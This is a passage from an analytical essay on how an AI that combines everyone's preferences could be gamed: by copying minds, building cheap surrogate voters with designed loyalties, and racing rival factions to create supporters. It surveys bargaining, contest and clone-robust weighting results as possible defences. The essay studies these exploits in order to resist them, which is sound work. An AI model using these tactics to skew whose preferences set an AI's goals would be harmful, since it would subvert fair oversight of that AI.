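A rule that maximizes total utility is as easy to exploit as a majority vote. With two A's, the total is 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*, which is highest when the whole planet is settled. Under Nash bargaining, the outcome shifts more gradually as A's are added. The second A raises the settled fraction from 50% to 67%, but the tenth raises it only from 90% to 91%, and B always keeps something. This is an advantage when copies are expensive. When they are nearly free, B's share is too small to matter much.

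B could also make copies. With *m* B's, the settled fraction is *n*/(*n* + *m*), so each side's share of Mars equals its share of the copies, as in the wasteful spending contest from the previous section.

In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) showed that under Nash bargaining, making copies of a party has the same effect as giving it more weight. He dropped Nash's requirement that parties in identical positions get the same, and kept the other conditions. The two-party rules this allows are the ones you get by replicating the players and then applying Nash's original formula.

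The last column of the table shows the result if the A's share one unit of weight. Each A then has weight 1/*n*, and multiplying together *n* factors of *x* to the power 1/*n* gives *x*, so the result goes back to 1/2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that dividing a theory's credence between identical versions of it therefore doesn't change the weighted formula's result, as in the parliament. But the formula works equally well if each copy has its own unit of weight, so the designers need some other basis for choosing between the two.

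### How a good compromise absorbs extra weight

Copying works best when two parties want exactly opposite things, as A and B do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two parties choosing between two options and lotteries over them, where each party gets its worst available result if they disagree. They prove that the Nash solution gives each option a chance equal to the weight of the party that wants it. Proportional-chances voting does the same, so 80 settlers facing 60 preservers would have a 57% chance of settling Mars under either rule.

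A third option can change this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a compromise worth 70% to both parties and find that the Nash solution selects it whenever each party has at least 30% of the weight. So the settlers' doubling has no more effect under Nash bargaining than it had in the parliament.

The range can be much wider when the parties bargain over several things at once. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She is torn between two moral theories. Total utilitarianism strongly favors spending the money on extinction risk and slightly favors killing the one. Common-sense morality strongly favors letting the two die and slightly favors helping the homeless. If she handles the choices separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin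 for each. If she handles them together, she can follow each theory where its preference is strong, by letting the two die and spending the money on extinction risk. Both theories give this combination a score of 9 on a scale from −10 (worst) to 10 (best).

Suppose two groups of constituents hold these views, and one group starts copying itself. If they bargain over the choices separately, every copy improves that group's odds. If they bargain over both choices together, Nash's formula selects the same package until one group has more than 95% of the weight, which means outnumbering the other by more than 19 to 1.

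Bargaining over many issues together is probably the best protection that compromise rules can offer against copying, but it is hard to do. Newberry and Ord also think that broader decisions leave more room for compromise, but they warn that such decisions make the parliament's choice much harder to work out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count it against Nash bargaining that the result depends on how someone groups the decisions, since in practice nobody can consider every decision at once. An AI that can extrapolate everyone's wishes might come closer to doing so than Jenny can. Even so, 19 to 1 is not a high barrier when copies are easy to make, because a group that starts out equal in size passes it after five doublings.

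### What designed preferences add

Someone who can choose a supporter's preferences has more options than someone who can only make copies. The most obvious one, building a mind with extremely strong desires, doesn't work in either method. In Nash bargaining, doubling A's utility function doubles the product for every outcome, so the best outcome stays the same. In the moral parliament, a theory can't gain seats by treating every decision as extremely important. Newberry and Ord consider this an advantage over methods that add up utilities, in which a theory with very high stakes can dominate even if it is very improbable.

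Attitudes to risk do affect the split. Suppose B's utility is the square root of 1 − *x*. B is then risk-averse, and values a guarantee of keeping a quarter of Mars untouched as much as a 50% chance of keeping all of it untouched. A is still risk-neutral, and values a guarantee of half of Mars as much as a 50% chance of all of it. The product is now *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 2/3, so one A gets as much from this risk-averse B as two A's would get from a risk-neutral B.

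Many people are risk-averse when a lot is at stake, so a creator could gain, up to a point, by building supporters who aren't. But if A actively enjoys risk and B is risk-neutral, then any division of the planet is worse for A, and no better for B, than a suitable lottery for the whole planet. The Nash solution would be an even lottery, which would return A to a 50% chance.

A creator could also build a mind that cares little if the negotiations fail. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, a party that gains little from an agreement is in a stronger position. If disagreement gives A a utility of *d* and B nothing, A's share is the *x* that maximizes (*x* − *d*)(1 − *x*), which is (1 + *d*)/2. With *d* at 0.2, A gets 60%. With *d* at 0.8, A gets 90%, as much as nine copies would get if disagreement gave them nothing. Human negotiators often pretend to be content without a deal, and an AI that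 understands its constituents well could detect the pretence, but a mind designed this way really would be content.

The disagreement point can also protect incumbents. Suppose that without an agreement B gets 0.4 and A gets nothing. However many A's there are, they can't settle more than 60% of the planet, because B would be better off refusing. In this example, each side gets what it would have had anyway, and the parties divide only the rest by weight. A generous disagreement point for incumbents may therefore matter more than any limit on copying.

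It is not obvious what the disagreement point should be, however. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several possibilities for moral theories, and each has an equivalent for constituents:

- Each party gets the worst result available to it. This gives incumbents nothing to fall back on, so copying can take almost everything.
- The AI does nothing. Incumbents would then keep roughly what they have now, but people who have very little now would keep very little.
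- A lottery picks one party to decide everything, with chances in proportion to weight. Copying then counts twice, because it improves the copier's odds in the lottery as well as its weight in the formula. In the example with the 70% compromise, the settlers could begin to pull the outcome their way with 77 members instead of 141.

A designed constituent might also care about only one thing. Suppose A and B bargain over Mars and Venus, and B wants to preserve both planets equally. If A wants to settle both equally, each side gets half of what it wants. If A cares only about Mars, B can trade Mars for Venus, and the Nash solution gives A all of Mars without any copies. B still gets half of what it wants, but someone who cared only about preserving Mars would be much worse off.

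### Splitting a pie and joining forces

In the Mars example, all the A's want the same thing, but copies may instead each want something for themselves and plan to pool it later. In Yudkowsky's (2008) dialogue *The Bedrock of Fairness*, three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, find a pie in a forest. Yancy thinks they should divide it into equal thirds, but Zaire claims half because he is hungry. In the comments, a reader called Dynamically_Linked asked why Zaire doesn't divide himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each copy, and merge again, ending up with half the pie. The comment appeared two years before the Dr. Evil story. The same reader also wondered whether Zaire might bring a dog and claim an equal share for it.

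Nash bargaining would not stop Zaire. If everyone's utility equals their share of the pie, the product of four shares is largest when each is a quarter. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) compares Nash's rule with an alternative from Kalai that was meant to prevent this kind of trick. Kalai's rule gives every party the same fraction of the most it could get. This works for Mars, where the most any A could get is the whole planet settled and the most B could get is the whole planet untouched, so *x* is 1/2 however many A's there are.

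It doesn't work for the pie, because each half of Zaire could in principle eat the whole pie, and so could Xannon and Yancy, so each of the four still gets a quarter. The 1986 paper proves more generally that Kalai's rule resists replication as Kalai defined it, but not if a player can divide its winnings among its agents however it likes.

The economist John Harsanyi noticed the opposite effect, known as the joint-bargaining paradox, in which people can do worse by joining forces. If Xannon and Yancy negotiate as a single party, there are now two parties and each gets half the pie. Xannon and Yancy end up with a quarter each, instead of the third each would have had separately. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that under their version of the Nash solution, forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining,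 where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but it can in other situations.

Zaire's trick and Harsanyi's paradox both arise because the rule counts parties regardless of how many people each one contains. Humans can do little to exploit this beyond choosing whether to negotiate together. Artificial persons who could split and merge at will, like those Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine, would have a strong incentive to split before the bargaining and merge afterwards.

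One way to remove the paradox is to give each group weight according to its size. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) studies a model in which people who join a coalition keep their individual chances to make proposals. A coalition's weight then equals its size, and joining one is no longer a disadvantage in convex games, where a new member contributes more to a larger group than to a smaller one. Xannon and Yancy would get two-thirds of the pie between them. But this rule also counts every copy in full when it sets the weight of a group of copies.

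The designers could instead ignore a group's size. In Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining*, two groups divide a fixed sum, and each needs a certain majority of its own members to approve the deal. A group's total doesn't depend on how many members it has, so adding copies would gain it nothing. But the total is larger if the group requires a larger majority, so copies that each wanted a share could gain by requiring unanimity among themselves.

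*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives from a few general principles a family of rules in which a group's power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 0 ignores size, an exponent of 1 counts every member fully, and other rules fall in between. With an exponent of 1/2, nine copies count as three, so nine A's facing one B would settle 75% of Mars instead of 90%.

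All of these rules depend on deciding who belongs to which group, which is difficult. Xannon and Yancy are two people negotiating together, and it seems unfair to give them less because of it. Zaire's halves, however, were one person a minute ago. A rule that is fair to Xannon and Yancy and also stops Zaire from gaining by splitting has to take account of where the parties came from. Nash's formula contains only the parties' utilities, their weights and the disagreement point, so the weights have to reflect that history.

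### Weights based on real bargaining power

Perhaps the designers should let each party's weight follow its actual bargaining power, meaning how much it could help or harm the others, instead of trying to choose fair weights. Copies in storage own nothing, do no work and can't obstruct anyone, so they would add nothing to their creator's weight, and nobody would have to decide whether the copies were separate people.

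This approach would also satisfy the commenter on Arbital's page who doubted that powerful parties would accept equal weights. Shulman and Bostrom note that weights based on bargaining would stop minds with extraordinary needs or desires from claiming more than they have the power to secure.

But Shulman and Bostrom object that this comes dangerously close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of whether the vulnerable have any power. Small children and uncontacted tribes, whom Yudkowsky wanted to include as equals, would count only as far as someone more powerful cared about them. The rule would be an odd way to stop a rich person from buying influence, since it gives the rich more weight before they make any copies.

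It also wouldn't stop people from gaining weight by making useful copies. A thousand emulated engineers who run a power grid would have real bargaining power, and so would anyone who can tell them what to do.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a version of the argument that favors humans. If humans were much more powerful than digital minds, some bargaining-based theories of fairness would entitle humans to a correspondingly large share of the world's resources. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. The argument would protect humans only while they remained more powerful. If digital minds came to do most of the work and run most of the infrastructure, the same principle would give most of the weight to them or their owners.

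## Building new minds with chosen preferences

Each copy of Dr. Evil would prefer to be the ruler himself and would cost as much to run as the original. Someone who designs new minds can avoid both problems. He can build supporters who want him in particular to rule, and make them as cheap as the eligibility rules allow.

Bostrom and colleagues describe an election scenario in which a digital mind that wants more political influence can copy itself or create surrogates. Surrogates are new minds that use fewer resources, share its voting preferences and still qualify to vote.

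### What a designer would build

A designer can use any test of who counts as a constituent as a specification for what to build. Rawls treated the capacities that make someone a person as a "range property", which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain with his example of a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the center. Everyone who has the capacities to at least the minimum degree counts equally, so clever people don't get extra rights. But a designer therefore gains nothing by building minds that exceed the minimum. If an emulated human costs $1,000 and the simplest mind that qualifies costs $10, the same budget buys a hundred times as many surrogates.

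The AI's builders could set a harder test, but some humans might fail it. They could also require consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman think significant degrees of consciousness take significant computation, which would make a surrogate more expensive, though nobody knows by how much. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject a consciousness requirement. They would presume that a being is our equal if its competence and autonomy seem indistinguishable from ours, because they think it is insulting to make prospective citizens prove what is going on inside them. This policy is humane, but a designer could exploit it.

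The designer then chooses the preferences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that developers could make an AI's commitment to justice more durable than a human's. They could also test it, for example by simulating elections in which the AI is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. A faction could use the same methods to test loyalty, putting each candidate AI through a thousand simulated debates and releasing only those that never changed sides.

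Finally, the designer can make the surrogates differ on everything except the cause. If a faction that wants to settle Mars did this, a rule against duplicates based on whole minds would not apply to the surrogates, because they would be too varied. A rule based only on opinions about Mars would apply to them, but also to ordinary people who happen to agree.

One of the better reasons for refusing extra weight to Dr. Evil's copies is that each of them remembers deciding to cheat. That reason does not apply to a surrogate, which made no such decision and may not even know why it exists. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving an AI specific motivations is not generally wrong, so creating a surrogate need not involve any wrongdoing apart from the attempt to gain influence. In this respect surrogates are like children whose family had them in the hope of winning elections.

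### Voters, products and children

Four cases show how hard it is to write a rule against surrogates that spares everybody else.

| Case | Speed | Cost to the creator | Control over preferences | Aim is influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faction builds voters for its cause | Hours or days | Low | Nearly complete | Yes |
| A firm sells AI minds that share its outlook | Months | None, if customers cover it | High, but partly accidental | No |
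| Parents raise children in their beliefs | About 18 years | High | Limited | Rarely |
| A group has a high birth rate | Generations | High | Limited | Sometimes |

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company called OpenMind, whose AI, Emma, has mental capacities similar to those of an ordinary adult. OpenMind doesn't let Emma develop or express political views, to avoid angering any of its users. The paper argues that denying her a vote and other political rights plausibly wrongs her. But if Emma and ten million similar AIs did get the vote, OpenMind's policy would keep them neutral only on subjects that users argue about. They might well share their trainers' outlook on subjects that users ignore, such as how to regulate companies like OpenMind.

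Unlike the firm, the faction creates minds in order to shift the result. That intent is a good reason to punish a creator, but a poor way to decide how much the created minds should count. The ten million Emmas would shift the result by the same amount whether or not OpenMind had planned it. A faction could also hide its intent by setting up a company and selling its voters as assistants.

The cost of creating a mind doesn't help much either. Raising a child takes years of work, while a surrogate may be cheap, but customers pay OpenMind to create more minds. A fee on each new mind would deter a poor faction but not a rich one.

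Speed is more important. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population and doubles every 25 years, while the rest of the population stays the same size. It will reach half the population in about 80 years. If it doubles every hour, it will get there in a little over three hours, which is too short a time for other people to argue with the group or change the rules, or for its members' grandchildren to leave, as they could over 80 years. A rule could make every new mind wait eighteen years before it counts, as children do before they vote. That would prevent sudden takeovers, but a faction could build minds that keep the same opinions throughout the wait.

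The more reliably a creator can choose a new mind's preferences, the more influence the creator gains from it. Suppose a new constituent agrees with its creator with probability *p* and otherwise takes the opposite side. The creator gains an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, votes. If children are equally likely to agree or disagree with their parents, the parents gain no votes on average. If three-quarters of children agree, each child adds an average of half a vote. A well-designed surrogate adds almost a full vote because it nearly always agrees with its creator.

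A further objection is that a surrogate's preferences are not its own, because somebody else put them there. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a similar objection to AI personhood. They reply that upbringing and education also limit which values humans find appealing, and that what matters is whether people can revise their values. They see no reason to think that AIs would be worse at this than people, and suggest that AIs might be better. This is a good defense of the surrogate's status as a person, but it doesn't remove the creator's advantage, because the creator needs only a mind that *will not* change its opinion, even if it could.

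None of these differences justifies telling a surrogate that it matters less than a child. Speed and control are good reasons to have a rule about surrogates, but they concern what happens if people can create surrogates freely. They therefore support limits on creators, such as bans on some designs, more directly than they support giving less weight to the minds already made.

### Extra votes for whoever is in control

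Corporations raise a similar problem, and the law has a simpler answer for them. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional persons, which exist only because the law creates them, from non-fictional persons, such as humans, whom the law recognizes. They warn that letting corporations vote could give the people who run them several votes. If a woman registered a hundred companies and each could vote, she would have 101 votes, including her own.

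Those would all be her votes because a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes. Refusing to count the companies therefore leaves out nobody's preferences. Closing them would also be acceptable. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that governments can dissolve corporations at their discretion, including any that an AI runs, but cannot revoke a natural person's fundamental rights.

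Whether this argument applies to a designed constituent depends on whether the constituent would switch sides if its creator did. The woman's companies would switch with her. So would an AI that asks its owner how to vote, or one whose preferences its owner can rewrite at any time. Counting such an AI gives its owner an extra vote. But if a zealot builds a surrogate and then sets it free, the surrogate will keep supporting the cause even if he stops. He no longer controls it, so a rule against controlled voters would not exclude it. He also loses very little by giving up control, since he doesn't expect to abandon the cause.

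A mind that sincerely wants whatever its creator wants is a harder case. Its vote would follow the creator's as reliably as the vote of a company he controlled, yet it may be a conscious being with a life of its own. Opponents of women's suffrage argued that wives would merely double their husbands' votes, and that history is a reason for caution about excluding anyone because someone else shapes their choices. Democracies use the secret ballot to protect dependent voters who privately disagree, but it would not change the vote of a mind that sincerely agrees with its creator.

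### The race to build supporters

If one faction can buy supporters, its rivals have a reason to buy them too. The earlier example of ten people competing for $100 was a Tullock contest, and the version with two factions is easy to work through. Suppose A and B each value full control of the AI's goals at *V*, and value half the control at half as much. A spends *x* on new minds and B spends *y*, and each gets influence in proportion to its spending. A's payoff is

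*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Spending one more dollar brings A about *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² dollars' worth of influence, so A keeps spending until this falls to one dollar. B does the same. Since their positions are identical, *x* equals *y*, the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1, and each spends *V*/4. Each ends up with half the control, just as if neither had built anyone, but together they have spent half of what the prize is worth. As before, neither can gain by stopping alone.

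*Optimal Sequential Contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) gives the solution for any number of equal players. When *m* factions compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*m* − 1)/*m*², for a total of *V*(*m* − 1)/*m*. Three factions together spend two-thirds of the prize's value.

This calculation leaves out the supporters each side already has. Suppose A and B have 4 billion each, and control is worth $1 trillion to either side. Each side still wants $250 billion worth of supporters, but its existing supporters now count toward that total, valued at the price of building a new mind. At $100 per mind, they are worth $400 billion, so neither side builds any. Both sides start building when the price falls below $62.50, and at half that price each builds another 4 billion. A cheaper design can therefore start a race between sides that had not been building minds. The threshold price would be higher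 if control were worth more than $1 trillion, as control of a very powerful AI probably would be.

The aggregation rule also matters. The model assumes that influence is proportional to spending, which is roughly true under Nash bargaining or a lottery when the factions want opposite things. If a majority vote instead gives everything to whoever spends more, no fixed amount of spending is stable for two equal factions, because each would want to spend slightly more than the other. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random between zero and *V*. Each spends *V*/2 on average, so their combined spending equals the full value of the prize on average.

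The model also assumes that every mind costs the same to build. If hardware runs short and each faction's total cost grows with the square of the number of minds it builds, the same calculation shows each faction wasting *V*/8, half as much as with constant costs. Other models give less reassuring results. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes one in which squared costs make the fraction of the prize consumed grow with the size of the prize, whereas in a standard Tullock contest that fraction stays the same.

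Finally, the model assumes that the money spent on surrogates is wasted. Surrogates who earn enough to support themselves would cost their faction little, and if they have good lives, some people would count that as a benefit. But their low cost would also remove the main limit on how many a faction will build.

### Starting first or being richer

When two equal factions compete, spending first gives no advantage. If B sees A spend *x*, its best reply is to spend √(*Vx*) − *x*. A's payoff is then √(*Vx*) − *x*, which is still largest when *x* is *V*/4. With three factions, the one that spends first does gain an advantage. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) includes a contest in which one player spends first and two others respond. The leader spends 37.5% of the prize and gets half the influence, while the other two get a quarter each. If all three moved at once, each would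 spend about 22% and get a third.

Hinnosaar also finds that players spend more in total when they can see what earlier players spent. Five players who move one at a time spend more in total than 24 who move at the same time. A public register of new minds might therefore make the race more wasteful, although any limit on creating minds would be hard to enforce without one.

Real factions could keep adding minds for years. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests with many rounds. In a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting a certain number of rounds ahead, the side that falls behind becomes discouraged, and total spending never approaches the value of the prize. If a side must win many rounds in a row, total spending can come very close to that value.

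A head start is more dangerous if time limits the factions more than money does. If supporters double every hour, a faction that starts ten hours early will have 1,024 times as many as its rival. The rival can't catch up by spending more if the AI combines everyone's preferences that day.

Being richer makes no difference in the basic model as long as both factions can afford *V*/4. But suppose control is worth $100 to each and B has only $4. A does best by spending $16, which gives it 80% of the influence and a net gain of $64, compared with the $50 it would get from half the control without a race. A technical lead has a similar effect. If both can afford to compete but A's surrogates cost a third as much as B's, each faction spends $18.75 and A gets 75% of the influence. A's net gain is then $56.25 and B's is $6.25.

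Equal factions would both benefit from an agreement to stop building supporters, but in these two examples only B would. A would refuse to stop in return for an equal share of control, and when B has only $4, A would insist on at least 64%.

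## Deciding what counts as one constituent, and discounting copies

Factions have a reason to compete to create supporters only if each new mind gives its creator more weight. If a thousand near-identical minds counted as one, copying would gain a faction almost nothing, although it could still design minds that differ in everything except their support for its cause. To apply this discount, an AI must first determine what counts as one constituent.

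### Two identical runs

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two computers that run the same emulation on the same inputs, and so are always in the same state, produce two streams of experience or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication.

One argument against Unification is that it implies copying a brain in agony adds no pain, so a person who cares only about pain would have no reason not to do it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if another brain somewhere were already in the state that the torture produces. Bostrom adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing anyone does can add pain or pleasure to the world.

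He also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers will get a reading of 3.1 by chance. Under Duplication, such observers are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. Under Unification, each possible experience happens exactly once, so wrong readings are as common as right ones.

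The case of the copied brain in agony is hard to answer and, unlike the arguments from infinity, doesn't depend on cosmology. The one explicit defense of Unification that Bostrom found is by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagines a surgeon swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. You don't move to the other side at any single step, yet you end up there, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience at every step, regardless of which brain we say ended up where.

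Duplication still doesn't give the pair two votes, because Bostrom sets personal identity aside and allows that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. His account of how one stream becomes two also suggests that votes shouldn't be counted by stream. He considers a conscious program running on a computer with copper wires. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of every wire changes nothing. If someone slides insulation along that line, there are two circuits, each able to respond to its own inputs, and Bostrom thinks the second stream begins at that point. Moving the two halves apart afterwards makes no further difference. He argues that leaky insulation can even produce a fractional number of experiences.

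If weight were proportional to the number of streams of experience, an owner could double a mind's weight by splitting its wiring lengthwise, and neither the mind nor anyone talking to it would notice. So even if Bostrom is right about how much pain there is, the number of streams is a poor guide to how much weight anyone's preferences should get.

### Minds that barely run, and minds that rejoin

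A compressed archive of a mind contains no experience while nobody runs it, which suggests giving stored minds no weight and running minds full weight. But this rule ignores differences in speed, and a mind can run at almost any speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains Hanson's reasoning that doubling a mind's speed roughly doubles the computing power it needs but leaves its memory needs about the same. Slowing a mind down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main expense.

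Suppose computing at human speed costs $1,000 a year and memory costs $1. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed then costs $2 a year, so the price of one ordinary emulation buys 500 slow ones. At a millionth of human speed, an emulation costs just over $1 a year and experiences about half a minute in that time. It is hard to see a moral difference between that emulation and a stored one that someone runs at human speed for half a minute once a year. Anyone who wanted votes for an archive of stored emulations could get them by running the emulations at a millionth of human speed.

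Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think a person has to last over time, because people exercise a sense of justice and pursue a conception of the good over a whole life. They suggest that an AI instance that runs for several minutes could be sentient, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person. This requirement would exclude copies that wake only for a moment, if their lives begin when someone makes them. But each copy remembers decades of life, and part of the dispute is whether those decades belong to it.

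The scientist who splits into a trillion branches to test a trillion hypotheses is a harder case still, because she isn't trying to cheat. Averaging over time doesn't help enough, because even if the branches last for only one hour of an eighty-year life, she averages about 1.4 million minds. Counting only those who will exist after the branches merge gives one, which seems right if the merged scientist keeps what each branch learned and cared about, but wrong if she plans to delete the branches that find nothing, since they may have more at stake than anyone. It would also invite people to promise a merger, collect the extra weight while the AI's goals are being set, and then change their minds.

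Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that "one person, one vote" depends on facts about humans that would not hold for artificial persons. The principle assumes that persons are discrete and easy to count, and that each citizen remains one individual in a more or less continuous body. They doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons a system contains if it can copy itself and merge with its copies or with other systems.

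In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy in a world of emulations, a commenter argues that equal rights make sense for humans because their abilities, needs and desires are so similar, while emulations could vary far more. Such variation may be a reason to doubt that all digital minds should have equal votes, but it is an odd reason to discount copies, because two copies of a person are more alike than any two humans.

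### How much a being matters, and how much say it gets

If two identical emulations are in pain, an AI deciding where to send help should probably count both, but it doesn't follow that each should have a separate say in the AI's goals. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo, a philosopher, distinguishes stakeholders, for whom a community makes decisions, from participants, who help make them. Young children, for example, are stakeholders in an election but not participants.

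Sebo also asks whether a being that is less likely to matter morally should have less political weight. He worries that humans would then rank themselves above AI systems, and AI systems would rank themselves above humans. Giving everyone equal weight avoids this, but then a being that may feel nothing counts as much as one that certainly feels.

Discounting a copy's say need not reduce its claim to good treatment. But that claim does little to protect a copy whose whole life depends on the AI's goals, as with Dr. Evil's copies. A discount is much safer for the copies if the designers rule out cruelty to any conscious being before they combine preferences.

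Whether a discount is fair also depends on what the vote is for. As Sebo says, a vote might collect diverse perspectives to find the truth, or it might add up preferences. A thousand minds that reason identically contribute little to a search for the truth, but how they reason doesn't matter if the aim is to add up preferences.

### Merging exact duplicates

The mildest discount is to count minds in identical states as one. This wrongs almost nobody, because two minds that stay in identical states could not vote differently.

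Counting only exact duplicates as one constituent is nearly useless against copying, because a single distinct memory turns a duplicate into a separate constituent. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) make the same complaint in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* about older protections against clones in voting theory, which offer no guarantee once someone adds a little noise to each copy. The rule also gives strange results when nobody is trying to gain weight. If two emulations have had identical experiences for years and one then sees a bird that the other misses, their combined weight doubles.

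### Weighting by unique experience

A rule could instead weight minds by how much distinct experience they have. If several minds remember the same years, those years count once, and the minds split the weight.

Weighting minds by their unique experience works well against a compressed archive of copies. If each of a trillion copies has had one second of experience that the others lack, together they have about 32,000 years of unique experience. Eight billion humans who have lived an average of thirty years have 240 billion years. The archive would therefore get less than one part in seven million of the total weight.

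However, the rule mostly just makes cheating harder. The copies would match the rest of humanity if each of them lived separately for about three months, which would take around two hours of clock time at a thousand times human speed. Each copy could spend that time watching different random static, and no two would have the same experience. The designers could refuse to count static, but then they would have to judge which experiences are different enough, and they might end up giving little weight to a monk who has kept the same schedule as his fellow monks for forty years.

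The young would do badly under any version. A twenty-year-old would have a quarter of the weight of an eighty-year-old. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that digital minds might differ dramatically in how much subjective time they live through, so age in years would not even measure how much they had lived.

### Weighting by computing speed

Hanson's proposal to give faster minds more votes removes the advantage of splitting into many slow, cheap copies, because it makes their votes the most expensive. If computing at human speed costs *c* a year and memory costs *m*, a mind running at *s* times human speed costs *cs* + *m* and gets *s* votes, so each vote costs *c* + *m*/*s*. With the prices above, a vote costs $2,000 for a mind running at a thousandth of human speed, $1,001 at human speed, and almost exactly $1,000 at a thousand times human speed.

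But people can still buy votes. A billion dollars buys about a million, whether the buyer runs a million ordinary minds or one extremely fast one. Weighting votes by speed therefore comes close to the option that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn rejected, in which voting power depends on spending. Humans with biological brains couldn't buy extra speed, however much they spent.

It would be better to cap each mind at one vote and give slower minds a fraction of a vote. A rich emulation would then gain no votes from faster hardware. The cheapest vote would cost $1,001 a year, compared with about $1 if every running mind got a full vote. That would deter many people but not a billionaire. The rule would also hurt poor digital minds. An emulation who could afford to run only at half speed would have half a vote, and an employer could cut its workers' votes by slowing down their computers.

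### Weighting by difference from others

The most promising discount reduces a mind's weight the more it resembles the others. A trillion near-copies would form one tight cluster with about as much weight as a single mind.

Giving each cluster of similar minds one share also discounts ordinary people, because they form clusters too. Suppose that in a town of a hundred people, ninety think much alike and ten are eccentrics who resemble nobody. The ninety form one cluster and each eccentric is a cluster of one, so the ninety together get 9% of the weight and the eccentrics get 91%. If similarity means having the same opinion about Mars, then sixty people who want to preserve it and forty who want to settle it get equal weight, and it no longer matters which side has more supporters.

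A much more careful rule can also discount genuine agreement. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) tested one on a simulated news feed of 26 posts, including six similar posts from independent users. An attacker then added twenty variants of another post. With equal weights, the attacker's posts took up almost half of the feed. The careful rule cut this to about the share of a few independent posts, but also cut the share of the six genuine posts. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable. If real and coordinated agreement look alike on whatever scale the rule uses, any protection against repetition must affect both.

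Comparing whole minds would discount ordinary majorities less than comparing opinions would, because people who vote the same way usually differ in other respects. But it would fail to discount designed minds with varied personalities, and it would require the AI to examine everyone's inner life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read Rawls as refusing to let the state examine citizens in this way. In his just society, the strength of a citizen's desires doesn't determine the weight of her claims, which they attribute to respect as well as to the difficulty of measuring desires. Many citizens might be insulted to learn that they had less say because their minds were too similar to other people's.

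### The mathematics of clone-robust weighting

The work by Berriaud, Wattenhofer and Wangsutthitham lets us say exactly what a similarity discount can achieve. Their rules start from a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two items, which is zero for exact duplicates. For minds, it might combine differences in memory, temperament and preferences. The designer has to choose the distance, since the rules don't determine it. A weighting rule then gives each constituent *x* a weight *w*(*x*), and the weights add up to 1.

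Berriaud and Wattenhofer want such a rule to satisfy five axioms. Below, *w*′ is the weight after a change, ε is any tolerance, however small, and δ is a distance small enough to stay within that tolerance.

- Positivity: everyone has some weight. *w*(*x*) > 0.
- Symmetry: if the constituents can trade places without altering any of the distances between them, those who trade places have equal weight. When *x* moves to σ(*x*), *w*(*x*) = *w*(σ(*x*)).
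- Clone fairness: near-duplicates have nearly equal weight. If *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ δ, then |*w*(*x*) − *w*(*y*)| ≤ ε.
- Continuity: small changes in the constituents cause small changes in weight. If nobody moves farther than δ, then |*w*′(*x*) − *w*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x*.
- Locality: adding a near-duplicate of *x* hardly affects anyone far away. If the newcomer is within δ of *x*, then |*w*′(*z*) − *w*(*z*)| ≤ ε for every *z* at a distance of at least α from *x*.

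The distance α sets how far the effects of copying can spread. This version of locality covers one newcomer at a time, so a trillion small changes could add up. Berriaud and colleagues strengthen it to cover any number of newcomers at once. They also replace the unspecified tolerances with explicit limits. Clone fairness, for example, becomes |*w*(*x*) − *w*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *y*), where *L* depends only on the number of constituents.

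Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that symmetry and clone fairness conflict with another plausible axiom, class continuity, which requires a group of near-copies to have almost the same total weight as the original had alone. Suppose there is one stranger and a tight group of three copies. Class continuity and symmetry give the stranger 1/2 and the group 1/2. If the copies are equally far from each other, each gets 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one within the group, so the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. This remains true however tight the whole group is, so one copy can have twice the weight of another that is almost identical to it. They therefore keep clone fairness and give up class continuity.

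Their main construction treats every point in the space as a voter. Each point has one vote, which it divides equally among the constituents within a distance *r* of it. In symbols,

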